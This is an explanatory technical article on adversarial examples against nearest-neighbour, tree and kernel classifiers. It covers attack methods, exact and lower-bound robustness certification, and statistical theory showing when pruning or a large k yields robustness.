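# Defending nearest-neighbour and other non-parametric classifiers against adversarial examples: class separation and adversarial training compared

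## What makes a nearest-neighbour classifier robust or fragile?

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by comparing it with stored examples whose labels are already known. To label a photograph of an animal, it finds the closest stored photographs and copies their label. Statisticians have studied the method since the early 1950s. Like most other classifiers, it can often be made to give the wrong label by a small, deliberately chosen change to the input. Researchers have proposed two families of defence: keeping examples of different classes far apart, and adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training process. Comparing them requires precise definitions of the classification rule, what the attacker may do, and how to measure the results.

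### The rule and the attacker

Each input is a point with m coordinates. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, m is 784, one coordinate per pixel. The k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) finds the k stored points closest to the input, usually in Euclidean distance, and outputs their most common label. With k = 1, it outputs the label of the closest point.

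A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier trains only by storing its data, which is why Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, call it a "lazy" technique. It is also non-parametric, meaning that its complexity grows with its training data, whereas a neural network of a given design has the same number of parameters however much data it trains on. The term is slightly misleading, since somebody still has to choose k and the distance measure. Decision trees and random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) are also non-parametric. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, describe such methods as local predictors, meaning that the output depends on labelled points near the input.

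A 1-NN classifier divides the input space into cells, one around each stored point. Each cell contains the inputs closer to its stored point than to any other. The walls between cells are flat, and the decision boundary consists of the walls that separate cells with different labels. An attacker tries to push an input through a wall in that boundary.

An adversarial example is an input that a small, deliberately chosen change has moved across a decision boundary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies this technique as "evasion", in which the attacker modifies inputs to a trained classifier. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning. Researchers demonstrated evasion against linear spam filters in 2004, before the current interest in neural networks. Evasion also works on physical objects, and researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier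 by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

Evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the system. For k-NN, that means every stored point and its label, the value of k, the distance metric, and any neural network that processes the input first. NIST's definition also includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the particular defence. Real attackers often know less, but this assumption tests the worst case, because a defence that works only while the attacker doesn't know about it may fail suddenly. k-NN has no gradient for an attacker to follow, so the standard attacks on neural networks don't apply to it directly, but other methods can still find its decision boundaries.

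"Small" needs a ruler. Write v for the change, a list of m numbers. Two norms dominate the literature:

‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₘ²)

‖v‖∞ = the largest of |v₁|, |v₂|, …, |vₘ|

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have. The L2 norm is ordinary length, and under it the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. Under the L-infinity norm, every pixel may change by up to ε at once, but none may change by more. In two dimensions, the allowed changes fill a circle under L2 and a square under L-infinity.

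The L-infinity and L2 sizes of the same change can differ greatly in high dimensions. If a change moves each of m coordinates by ε, its L2 length is ε√m. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, public leaderboards use budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Hagai and Weiss (2024) calculate in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* that, with CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates, the L-infinity budget permits an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Calling a classifier "robust" therefore means very little without stating the norm and the budget.

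### Keeping score

For a classifier f and an input x, the robustness radius is the size of the smallest change that alters the label:

ρ(f, x) = min { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

Strictly, the radius is an infimum, since the boundary itself may belong to either side. The definition doesn't depend on the correct label, so a classifier that outputs "cat" for everything has an infinite radius at every input, even though it is useless. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) point out in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that only a constant classifier can have a radius above some fixed positive size everywhere, because any other classifier has a boundary and some inputs lie right next to it. They therefore consider only inputs drawn from the real data distribution, and define astuteness as the probability that such an input gets the correct label *and* has a radius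 of at least r.

On a test set of n labelled inputs, the corresponding quantities are

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ + v) = yᵢ for every v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Since v = 0 is among the allowed changes, robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because the definition covers every allowed v. A tester who runs an attack and fails to find a harmful v hasn't shown that none exists, so attacks alone can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it. Proofs can only underestimate it, because they leave out inputs that are safe but that the proof method can't handle. Computing the exact figure is NP-hard for neural networks in general, as Prach and Lampert (2024) note in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. For 1-NN,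 Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave a polynomial-time method in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*. On MNIST, they found that 1-NN mislabelled 3.41% of unchanged test digits and 27.06% once an attacker could move each pixel by up to 0.1, which gives a clean accuracy of about 97% and a robust accuracy of about 73%.

### The margin bound

Much of what follows relies on a small theorem. Suppose 1-NN labels an input x correctly, and the nearest stored point of any other class is δ farther from x than the nearest stored point of the right class. Then no L2 change to x smaller than δ/2 alters the label.

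The proof needs only the triangle inequality. If the attacker moves x by v, the distance from x to any given stored point changes by at most ‖v‖. So when ‖v‖ < δ/2,

distance from x + v to the nearest right-class point ≤ d + ‖v‖ < d + δ/2

distance from x + v to the nearest other-class point ≥ d + δ − ‖v‖ > d + δ/2

and the nearest stored point still has the right label. Hagai and Weiss prove the theorem in this form. The factor of a half is there because one step can do double duty, taking the input away from the right class and towards the wrong one.

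For example, if x is at (0, 0), with one stored point of the same class at (1, 0) and one of another class at (0, 2), then d = 1 and δ = 1, and the bound is 0.5.

The true radius is larger. The label flips where the two stored points are equally far away, which is along their perpendicular bisector, and the distance from x to that line is

(2² − 1²) / (2√5) = 3 / (2√5) ≈ 0.67

The numerator is the difference between the two squared distances from x, and √5 is the distance between the stored points. The closest point on the bisector is (−0.3, 0.6). The best direction runs parallel to the line joining the two stored points, so the step also moves the input away from the same-class point. Moving straight up the vertical axis, toward the other-class point, reaches the bisector only after a distance of 0.75. Wang, Liu and colleagues corrected an earlier claim on this matter, noting that the smallest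 attack need not lie on a line from the input to a stored point, and that a search confined to such lines can overestimate the radius by an arbitrarily large factor.

With only two stored points, how far the true radius exceeds δ/2 depends on where they sit relative to x. If they are at distances 1 and 2 on opposite sides of x, at (1, 0) and (−2, 0), the true radius is exactly 0.5, which equals δ/2. If they are on the same side, at (1, 0) and (2, 0), it is 1.5. The two distances alone therefore can't give a better bound, but for a particular input δ/2 may be much smaller than the true radius.

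The argument works in any norm, provided that the classifier's distance and the attacker's budget use the same one, but often they don't. If 1-NN uses Euclidean distance and the attacker has an L-infinity budget of ε, the guarantee requires ε√m < δ/2. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, δ must exceed about 3.48. This conversion is also pessimistic. In the two-point example, it guarantees safety up to an L-infinity radius of 0.35, while the true radius is 0.5.

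Touza (2026) proves a companion result for larger k in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*. In its plain Euclidean form, the k nearest neighbours stay the same as long as the input moves by less than half the difference between its distances to the k-th and (k+1)-th closest stored points. This condition is hard to meet when the stored data are dense, and it is stricter than necessary because the neighbours can change without changing the vote. With two classes and an odd k, the same triangle inequality gives a safe radius of half the difference between the input's distances to the (k+1)/2-th nearest stored point of each class.

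### Where the margin disappears

A 1-NN classifier can be fragile at x only where δ is small, and a single stored point can make δ small. In the example, adding one more point from the other class at (0, 1.1) reduces the radius at x from 0.67 to about 0.07. That point might be mislabelled or just unusual, and the other stored points do not prevent the drop.

A nearest-neighbour classifier can also be fragile at points far from the stored data. Suppose the stored set is r-separated, meaning that points with different labels lie at least 2r apart, and suppose x lies at distance s from a stored point of its own class. The other classes are then at least 2r − s away from x, and the margin argument gives a radius of at least r − s. If x itself is also at least 2r from the other classes, this improves to r − s/2. Either way, the guaranteed radius is r at a stored point and shrinks as s grows. Wang,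 Jha and Chaudhuri start from the same observation, that 1-NN is robust when oppositely labelled points are far apart and test points lie close to the training data.

Both requirements matter in practice, and Hagai and Weiss's measurements mostly concern the second. They built 45 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, such as dogs against frogs, and gave the attacker an L2 budget of 1.74. On the training images, which are themselves stored points, 1-NN had 100% robust accuracy in every problem, so the classes were far enough apart for this budget. On test images, its clean accuracy averaged 75% and its robust accuracy 53%, because many test images were not close enough to stored images of their own class.

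In principle, more data would close that gap. Prach and Lampert consider inputs with m coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and assume that some classifier is perfectly robust at an L-infinity budget of t. Then 37 × ⌈1/t⌉ᵐ random training examples are enough for 1-NN to average at least 99% robust accuracy at a budget of t/2, because nearly every test point will have a stored neighbour within t. For t = 0.1, this is 3,700 examples in two dimensions and 370 billion in ten. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, it is 37 followed by 784 zeros. This many examples is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer may be enough for real images, which occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Still, these figures help explain why people look for a better space in which to measure distance.

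### Raw inputs and latent representations

That better space usually comes from an encoder h, the part of a neural network that turns an input into a list of features, called the latent representation. With an encoder, k-NN can compare h(x) with the encoded stored inputs instead of comparing x with the stored inputs directly. A good encoder places images of the same kind of object near each other even when their pixels have little in common.

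The attacker, however, still changes x. Nobody hands the classifier a doctored list of features; the attacker alters the photograph, and the encoder carries the alteration forward. A margin between latent representations therefore protects the input only to the extent that the encoder doesn't amplify small changes. The relevant number is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which h can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the latent margin is δ, a change of size ‖v‖ to the input moves the representation by at most L‖v‖, and the label is safe while

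‖v‖ < δ / (2L)

With L = 100, a latent margin of 4 guarantees safety only up to 0.02. Multiplying every feature by ten makes the margin ten times wider but doesn't change robustness, because L also grows tenfold. Touza's theorem has the same form for a learned distance on raw inputs, with a stretch factor κ in place of L. Some networks keep L at 1 by using only layers that can't stretch distances, and Prach and Lampert use networks of this kind to get guarantees. Ordinary encoders have no such limit. However, an encoder that stretches distances a lot in some regions may stretch them much less around the inputs that matter, so the classifier may be more robust there than the bound guarantees.

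### Four defences under two names

A defender can apply both class separation and adversarial training to either the stored data or the encoder. Adversarial pruning removes the fewest stored points needed to make the rest r-separated. Adversarial augmentation adds attacked copies of training points, with their original labels, to the data the classifier uses. A separation loss trains an encoder to pull same-class latent representations together and push different classes apart. Adversarial training of an encoder fits the network on attacked versions of its training inputs, which are recomputed as training proceeds.

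Researchers do not distinguish between these names. When Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri report on "nearest neighbors with adversarial training", they mean augmentation, with no network involved. Augmentation adds new cells to the space but does not change the distance between any two inputs. Adversarial training of an encoder changes the distances and can leave the stored examples untouched. A poor result for augmented 1-NN on raw pixels is therefore not evidence against k-NN on top of an adversarially trained encoder. Success with pruning also doesn't carry over to separation losses, because these may increase the distance between classes only by increasing L.

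## How are adversarial examples found for a classifier that has no gradient?

Most attacks on neural networks follow a slope. A network's class scores change smoothly with the input, so an attacker can work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest of these attacks, moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

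v = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

For 1-NN, this formula gives v = 0. The output is constant inside each cell and jumps at the walls, so the gradient is zero inside the cells and doesn't exist on the walls. An attacker therefore can't use it to find the direction of the nearest wall.

The decision boundary may still be very close to the input. A tester who tried only gradient attacks would find no adversarial examples and might conclude that 1-NN was perfectly robust. It is also easy to overestimate robustness by a smaller amount. Researchers often score an attack by the average size of the changes it needs, which Yang and colleagues call empirical robustness. Like robust accuracy measured by attack, this average can overstate robustness but never understate it, so a large value may only mean that the attack is poor.

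### Straight lines and smooth substitutes

The simplest attack that works on 1-NN moves the input straight towards a stored point of another class until the label changes. It can't fail, because the stored point itself has the other label. It needs only a series of label checks along the line, but it can miss smaller changes that would also work. In the earlier two-point example, with x at (0, 0), a same-class point at (1, 0) and an other-class point at (0, 2), the attack changes the input by 0.75, though 0.67 would be enough. For larger k, Yang and colleagues tested a version called the direct attack, which aims at the centre of the k nearest points with a different label.

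Papernot and colleagues restored a gradient by attacking a smoothed copy of 1-NN. In the copy, every stored point z votes with a weight that falls off with its distance from x, and the share of the vote for class c is

p_c(x) = Σ exp(−‖z − x‖²) over stored points z in class c, divided by the same sum over all stored points

In the two-point example, the weights are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, so the right class gets 95% of the vote. Because that share changes smoothly as x moves, the attacker can run the fast gradient sign method on the copy and try the result on the real classifier.

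The copy's decision boundary differs from that of 1-NN. Suppose 25 points of the other class, rather than one, lie at distance 2. Their combined weight is 0.46, which exceeds the nearest point's 0.37, so the copy already mislabels x although 1-NN labels it correctly. Multiplying the squared distances by a constant above 1 brings the copy closer to 1-NN but also flattens the slope. With a constant of 10, the other class's share in the two-point example is about one part in ten trillion, which leaves the attacker very little gradient to follow.

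### One convex problem per cell

Yang and colleagues' region-based attack works directly with the classifier's cells. Each cell of a 1-NN classifier is a convex polyhedron, so it has flat walls and contains the straight line between any two of its points. Finding the point of a convex polyhedron closest to x is a routine optimisation problem, a linear program under L-infinity distance and a quadratic program under L2. Both problems are convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

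The attack solves one of these problems for each cell whose label differs from that of x, then keeps the solution closest to x. Every input with a different label lies in one of those cells, so no smaller change to x can alter its label. The distance from x to that solution is therefore the exact robustness radius, and the attack also proves robustness within that radius. The same reasoning applies to decision trees, whose leaves also divide the space into convex cells.

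Wang and colleagues use a similar formulation with fewer conditions. To bring x + v closer to a particular other-class point b than to any point a of the right class, the attacker needs

‖x + v − b‖² ≤ ‖x + v − a‖² for every right-class point a

The term ‖x + v‖² appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

2(x + v) · (b − a) ≥ ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

which is linear in v. Each right-class point therefore contributes one flat wall, its perpendicular bisector with b. The remaining stored points contribute nothing, since if x + v happens to be closer to one of them than to b, the label is still wrong.

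The attacker has to consider the walls together. If a second right-class point is added to the example at (−1, 0), the conditions become 4v₂ − 2v₁ ≥ 3 and 4v₂ + 2v₁ ≥ 3. Each wall is 0.67 away from x, but the smallest change that satisfies both conditions is (0, 0.75), where the walls meet. The extra point therefore raises the robustness radius to 0.75.

When the classifier stores all of MNIST, a single test digit has about 54,000 points from other classes, each with its own quadratic program. Wang and colleagues take the points in order of distance from the digit and skip any program that a quick calculation shows can't beat the best attack so far. They had to solve an average of only 2.53 programs per digit, and 100 digits took about three minutes.

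The quick calculation comes from duality. Every convex minimisation problem has a companion maximisation problem, its dual, and any candidate solution to the dual gives a value at or below the true minimum. An attacker who works on the original problem approaches the robustness radius from above, and a verifier who works on the dual approaches it from below. For 1-NN the two meet at the exact value. The verifier can also stop early with a bound that requires no optimisation at all:

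ρ ≥ min over b of max over a of (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖)

with negative values counted as zero. The fraction is the distance from x to the wall between a and b. To reach b's side, the attacker must cross every one of b's walls, including the farthest. In the three-point example the bound is 0.67, slightly below the true 0.75. It is never worse than the margin bound δ/2, because ‖b − a‖ can't exceed the sum of the distances from x to a and to b. On MNIST, it averaged 1.370 in L2, about 8% below the exact figure of 1.491.

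For neural networks, the error an attack achieves rarely matches the upper bound that verification gives. Wang and colleagues also tested a small convolutional network on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. An attack raised its error to 81.68%, but the verification method couldn't certify any digits, so the true error under attack could be anywhere from 81.68% to 100%. For 1-NN at the same budget, the attacked and certified errors are both the 27% already mentioned.

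### How much the weaker attacks missed

Yang and colleagues used exact radii to check the older attacks on nine two-class data sets, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. For each data set, they averaged the L-infinity size of the changes over 100 test points that 1-NN had labelled correctly. They first compressed each image in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) to 25 features, so the figures for those two sets don't measure changes to pixels.

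| Data set | Features | Direct attack | Smooth substitute | Exact attack | Direct ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| austr. | 14 | .442 | .379 | .151 | 2.9 |
| cancer | 10 | .223 | .358 | .137 | 1.6 |
| covtype | 54 | .130 | .246 | .066 | 2.0 |
| diabetes | 8 | .074 | .165 | .035 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST 0 v 6 | 25 | .080 | .187 | .029 | 2.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST 3 v 5 | 25 | .187 | .259 | .075 | 2.5 |
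| fourclass | 2 | .109 | .137 | .090 | 1.2 |
| halfmoon | 2 | .070 | .102 | .058 | 1.2 |
| MNIST 1 v 7 | 25 | .161 | .262 | .070 | 2.3 |

On most of the datasets, the direct attack made 1-NN look two to three times as robust as it was. The error was smallest on the two datasets with only two features, where the attack has few directions to miss. The smooth-substitute attack and a black-box attack, which uses only the classifier's output labels, both did worse than the direct attack on eight of the nine datasets.

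Wang and colleagues' L2 results on MNIST look quite different from Yang and colleagues' table. Moving towards a nearby other-class point needed an average change of 1.851, only 24% above the exact value, and the smooth substitute did better, at 1.616. Moving towards the average image of another class did much worse, at 4.561. The choice of norm probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. L-infinity counts only the largest coordinate change, so the best attack tends to move many coordinates by the full amount. A straight line towards a stored point may move one coordinate a long way and most others hardly at all. An attack that comes within a quarter of the exact value under one norm can be off by a factor of two under another.

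### More than one neighbour

For larger k, the label depends on which k stored points are nearest, so each possible set of k points has its own cell. The cells are still convex, and solving one problem per cell would still give the exact answer. With n stored points, though, there can be as many as

n! / (k! (n − k)!)

cells, which grows roughly as nᵏ when k is small. For 2,000 stored points, that is 2,000 cells at k = 1, about 1.3 billion at k = 3 and about 265 trillion at k = 5. Many of these are empty, because no input has that particular set of neighbours, but an attacker doesn't know in advance which ones. Each cell also comes with up to k(n − k) walls, or 5,991 of them at k = 3.

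Yang and colleagues' approximate attack searches only the cells that contain the 50 nearest stored points with a different label. For 1-NN, it matched the exact result on five of the nine datasets and came within .003 on the rest. For 3-NN, it easily beat the direct attack on most datasets, for example .097 against .221 on MNIST 1 versus 7, but there were no exact 3-NN figures to compare it with. The rise from .070 for 1-NN to .097 for 3-NN might mean that 3-NN is more robust, or only that the attack misses more of the closest adversarial examples.

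Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, gave evidence for the second explanation. They went back to gradients, with a better smooth stand-in for the vote. Their attack selects a few guide points near x, half from the right class and half from another class, and uses gradient descent to minimise

Σ max{ wᵢ(‖gᵢ − (x + v)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0 } + c‖v‖²

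Here gᵢ is a guide point, and η is the distance from the moving input to its k-th nearest neighbour. The weight wᵢ is +1 for other-class guides, which the attacker wants within that distance, and −1 for right-class guides, which should end up outside it. Δ is a tiny constant that avoids ties, and c controls how heavily the attack penalises large changes. Once a guide is on the desired side, its term becomes zero and no longer affects the search. In an earlier version of the attack, Sitawarin and Wagner chose the guides and η only at the start, so these became less relevant as the input moved. The new version updates them every 20 steps and restarts the search from several nearby points of the wrong class.

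They compared the attacks on MNIST threes and fives, using 2,000 stored images at full size. For 1-NN, the exact region-based attack found an average L2 change of 2.48 in 30 hours, while their gradient-descent attack found 2.75 in five minutes. At k = 5, the approximate region-based attack found 3.25 in 44 hours, while theirs found 3.09 in five minutes, so the approximate attack's search of 50 cells had missed smaller changes. An exact search doesn't have to take 30 hours. Wang and colleagues computed exact radii in minutes with 30 times as many stored images, but their shortcut works only for k = 1. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that it has found the smallest change.

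### Bounds from below

A lower bound would show how much attacks could still improve. Wang and colleagues extended theirs to larger k in two-class problems with an odd k. To win the vote, the attacker needs h = (k + 1)/2 other-class points among the k nearest, and each can have up to h − 1 right-class points closer to the adversarial example than it is. The bound therefore takes the h-th largest wall distance for each other-class point, then the h-th smallest of those results. The amount of computation doesn't depend on k.

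The bounds are looser when k is larger. On MNIST zeros and eights, the average radius for 1-NN was between 2.27, the lower bound, and 2.49, the average change the fast attack needed. For 9-NN, it was between 2.18 and 3.79. The second range contains the first, so these results don't establish whether 9-NN is more robust than 1-NN.

GeoAdEx, an algorithm from *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020), starts in the cell that contains x and searches outwards through neighbouring cells until it has provably found the nearest one with a different majority label. If time runs out first, the distance already covered is a valid lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because every cell within it has the original label. The search usually finishes only for k = 1, and a faster variant for larger problems guarantees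 neither an exact answer nor a valid lower bound.

Another approach is to solve an easier problem, which is to determine whether any change within a fixed budget can alter the label. Abstract interpretation, a technique that computer scientists developed for checking programs, does this by calculating with whole ranges of inputs at once. In the two-point example with an L-infinity budget of 0.4, each coordinate of the input can lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4. The squared distance to the right-class point then lies between 0.36 and 2.12, and the squared distance to the other-class point lies between 2.56 and 5.92. These ranges don't overlap, so no change within the budget can alter the label. The calculation is quick, even for large k, and it never certifies an input that an attacker could move across the boundary within the budget.

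The method fails to certify some safe inputs. At a budget of 0.48, the first range reaches 2.42 and the second starts at 2.31. Because the ranges overlap, the method can't certify the input, although the true radius is 0.5. The overlap is spurious, because the two extreme values require the first coordinate to be −0.48 and 0 at the same time. Methods that track how the distances vary together miss fewer safe inputs, but they still miss some.

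Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, removed that uncertainty for larger k at a fixed budget. Their method divides the space of allowed changes into hypercubes and uses a graph showing which stored points are closer than others to find every label that k-NN could output within the budget. Shakeel explains in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that an attack can succeed exactly when there is more than one such label. On seven standard data sets, the method verified more than 90% of the samples as robust. Finding the radius requires repeating the test at different budgets.

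### Attacking through an encoder

None of these exact methods works for k-NN on a network's features. The cells are still convex polyhedra in feature space, but the encoder is nonlinear, so their flat boundaries generally correspond to curved ones in input space, and the convex programs no longer apply.

Gradient attacks carry over to nearest-neighbour classifiers that compare encoder outputs. Sitawarin and Wagner replace each distance ‖gᵢ − (x + v)‖ in their formula with ‖h(gᵢ) − h(x + v)‖, where h is the encoder. The stand-in for the vote and the encoder are both differentiable, so the chain rule gives a gradient with respect to the pixels. The problem is no longer convex, even for fixed guides, and the search can get stuck, which is one reason to start it from several points.

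They used this attack on several MNIST classifiers that combine a network with k-NN, and compared it with their own earlier attack. An adversarially trained network on its own needed an average L2 change of 2.83. When k-NN used the features from that network's last convolutional layer, the earlier attack needed 2.93, so the combination looked slightly more robust than the network alone. The new attack needed only 2.30, which reversed the ranking. Plain 5-NN on pixels had also looked more robust than the network, but its figure fell from 3.32 to 2.19. All of these figures, including the network's, are upper limits on the average smallest change that fools the classifier, so a stronger attack could change the order again.

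In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) learned the stand-in by training a single extra layer to predict, from the encoder's features, what share of the k neighbours would belong to each class, with k = 75. An attacker can then differentiate through this layer and the encoder. Training the layer on the vote shares as well as the winning label gives it more information about inputs where the vote is close.

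On MNIST, one step of the fast gradient sign method cut the accuracy of k-NN from 99% to 44% when attacking the original network, and to 15% when attacking through the learned layer. Taking many small steps had a larger effect, cutting accuracy to 2% without the learned layer and 1% with it. On Fashion-MNIST, the many-step attack did slightly better without the learned layer, leaving 5.8% accuracy compared with 7.5%. The learned layer helps most when the attack is otherwise weak. A tester who ran only the one-step attack on the original network would have reported 44% robust accuracy on MNIST, when the real figure was at most 1%.

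## When does theory say that nearest neighbours are robust?

Attacks and certificates measure the robustness of one classifier on one data set, whereas statistical theory describes how a classification rule behaves as its number of stored examples grows without limit. The theory assumes that inputs and labels come from a fixed probability distribution. With two classes, 0 and 1, write η(x) for the probability that an input at x has label 1. If η(x) is 0 or 1, the label at x is certain. If η(x) = 0.9, one in ten inputs at x has label 0 on average, so the classes overlap there.

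The Bayes-optimal classifier outputs 1 where η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 elsewhere, and no classifier has higher clean accuracy. The clean accuracy of k-NN approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier as the number of stored examples n grows, provided that k also grows without limit and k/n shrinks to zero. These conditions don't guarantee that k-NN is robust to adversarial examples.

### A fixed number of neighbours

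Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that k-NN with a fixed k can become less robust as it stores more data. If the inputs have a probability density near x, and η is continuous there and strictly between 0 and 1, then the robustness radius of k-NN at x shrinks to zero as n grows.

To see why, suppose we draw many tiny, non-overlapping balls close to x. Once n is large enough, every ball contains at least k stored points, so the centres of different balls share no neighbours. The k neighbours of each centre have some fixed chance of all being labelled 0, and some fixed chance of all being labelled 1. With enough balls, each outcome almost certainly occurs at some centre. An attacker can therefore find points classified as 0 and points classified as 1 as close to x as they like.

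If η = 0.9 and k = 1, each centre gets the rarer label with probability 0.1, so with 44 balls there is a 99% chance that at least one centre gets it. If k = 5, a majority of the neighbours has the rarer label with probability 0.0086, and the attacker needs about 540 balls for the same chance. A larger fixed k increases the number of balls needed, but with enough balls the attacker is still likely to succeed.

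1-NN can be fairly accurate on clean data without being robust. If η = 0.9 everywhere, its clean accuracy tends to 82% as the training set grows, compared with 90% for the Bayes-optimal classifier, but its robust accuracy tends to zero at every positive perturbation budget.

The result depends on uncertain labels. If all inputs within slightly more than r of x are certain to have the same label, k-NN with a fixed k does become robust at radius r, because every stored point in that area has that label. The well-separated photographs of dogs and frogs in Hagai and Weiss's experiments are probably closer to this case.

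### How many neighbours are enough?

Where classes overlap, k has to grow with n. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri showed that for inputs with m coordinates, it is enough for k to grow slightly faster than

√(m n log n)

At that rate, k-NN becomes robust wherever the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust, apart from places where η is very close to 1/2.

The proof uses uniform convergence. At any one input, the vote of a large number of neighbours nearly always reflects the true probabilities. But the attacker can choose among infinitely many inputs near x and needs only one where the vote is misleading. Each input's neighbours form a group that a ball can pick out of the n stored points, and the number of different groups grows only as a power of n, with an exponent of about m + 1. A large enough k therefore makes it unlikely that *any* of these groups is misleading. k-NN then agrees with the Bayes-optimal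 classifier at every input the attacker can reach.

For MNIST, with 784 pixels and 60,000 stored digits, the formula gives a k of about 22,700, ignoring constant factors. MNIST has only about 6,000 images of each digit, so most of the k neighbours would have to be images of other digits. In two dimensions with a million stored points, k would be about 5,300, only about half a percent of the data. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri considered the required k too high for practical use, since a larger k needs more data and more computation. They left open whether k has to be this large, and proposed removing conflicting stored points and using 1-NN on the rest.

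### The r-optimal classifier

Matching the Bayes-optimal classifier may also be the wrong goal. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example in which η oscillates around 1/2 so quickly that every input has points with each Bayes-optimal label within distance r. The Bayes-optimal classifier then has a robust accuracy of zero at radius r, while a classifier that always outputs 1 has a robust accuracy of one half.

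Yang and colleagues defined a better target, the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible robust accuracy at radius r. To construct it, choose a region S_j for each class j so as to maximise

Σ_j P(the input lies in S_j and its label is j)

subject to the regions being at least 2r apart. The classifier then outputs j everywhere within r of S_j. When r = 0, this is the Bayes-optimal classifier.

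The gap must be 2r because a classifier that gives two inputs different labels cannot be robust at radius r at both if they are less than 2r apart. Their midpoint would be less than r from each, so the classifier would have to give it both labels. The robust regions of any classifier therefore satisfy the constraint. The sum above, applied to those regions, is the classifier's robust accuracy, so it cannot exceed the maximum.

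The r-optimal classifier can differ from the Bayes-optimal classifier. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 on an island from 0.45 to 0.55 and label 1 everywhere else, and let r = 0.1. The Bayes-optimal classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker can push every input on the island off it and push inputs up to 0.1 away onto it, which leaves a robust accuracy of 70%. Always answering 1 gives 90%, the best possible. Keeping an island requires a gap of 2r on each side between the inputs robustly classified as 0 and those robustly classified as 1, so it loses robust accuracy on a total width of 4r. Erasing the island loses only the island's own width. The r-optimal classifier therefore erases any island narrower than 4r.

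Adversarial pruning solves the same maximisation problem using stored points instead of the probability distribution, so Yang and colleagues describe it as a finite-sample approximation to the r-optimal classifier. They didn't prove that it converges to the optimum.

### Which rules become robust on separated classes?

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved this, starting with the easier case where the distribution is r-separated, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. They call a method r-consistent if, as the training set size n grows, its robust accuracy at any budget slightly below r becomes at least as high as the best possible at r.

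On r-separated data, k-NN is r-consistent if k/n tends to zero, even with k = 1. With enough data, nearly every test input has a training point of its own class very close to it, so the radius that the margin bound guarantees approaches r.

Histogram classifiers can fail on the same data. They divide the space into boxes, split any box that contains too many stored points, and take a majority vote in each box. An empty box gets a default label. Suppose half of the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, with label +1, and the other half between 0.5 and 1, with label −1. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 stays empty and gets the default label, −1. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push every input between 0.15 and 0.25 into that box. Those inputs are 20% of the total, so robust accuracy stays at 80% however much data the classifier stores, although clean accuracy reaches 100%. The 1-NN boundary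 lies close to 0.375, halfway across the gap, so both its clean and robust accuracy reach 100%.

In a kernel classifier, every stored point votes with a weight that falls with distance. The classifier is r-consistent if the weights fall faster than any power of the distance and the distance scale shrinks as n grows. The Gaussian weights in the smoothed copy of 1-NN that Papernot and colleagues attacked fall fast enough. If the weights level off at some distance, the classifier may not be r-consistent. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example with 10% of the data at −1, with one label, and 90% at 1, with the other. An input that an attacker moves from −1 to −0.7 is still much closer to its own class, but both groups are now at distances where the weights have levelled off, so every point counts equally and the larger group wins the vote.

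They checked these predictions on half-moons, an artificial two-dimensional data set of two interlocking crescents. With no noise and a budget of 0.1, the robust accuracy of 1-NN rose towards 100% as the training set grew. The histogram classifier's robust accuracy fell towards 50%, probably because its boxes became smaller and more of those near the crescents were empty.

### What pruning adds when classes overlap

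Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that k-NN on adversarially pruned data is r-consistent for every distribution, including those with overlapping classes, again provided that k/n shrinks to zero. The result covers 1-NN, which without pruning loses all robustness wherever labels are uncertain.

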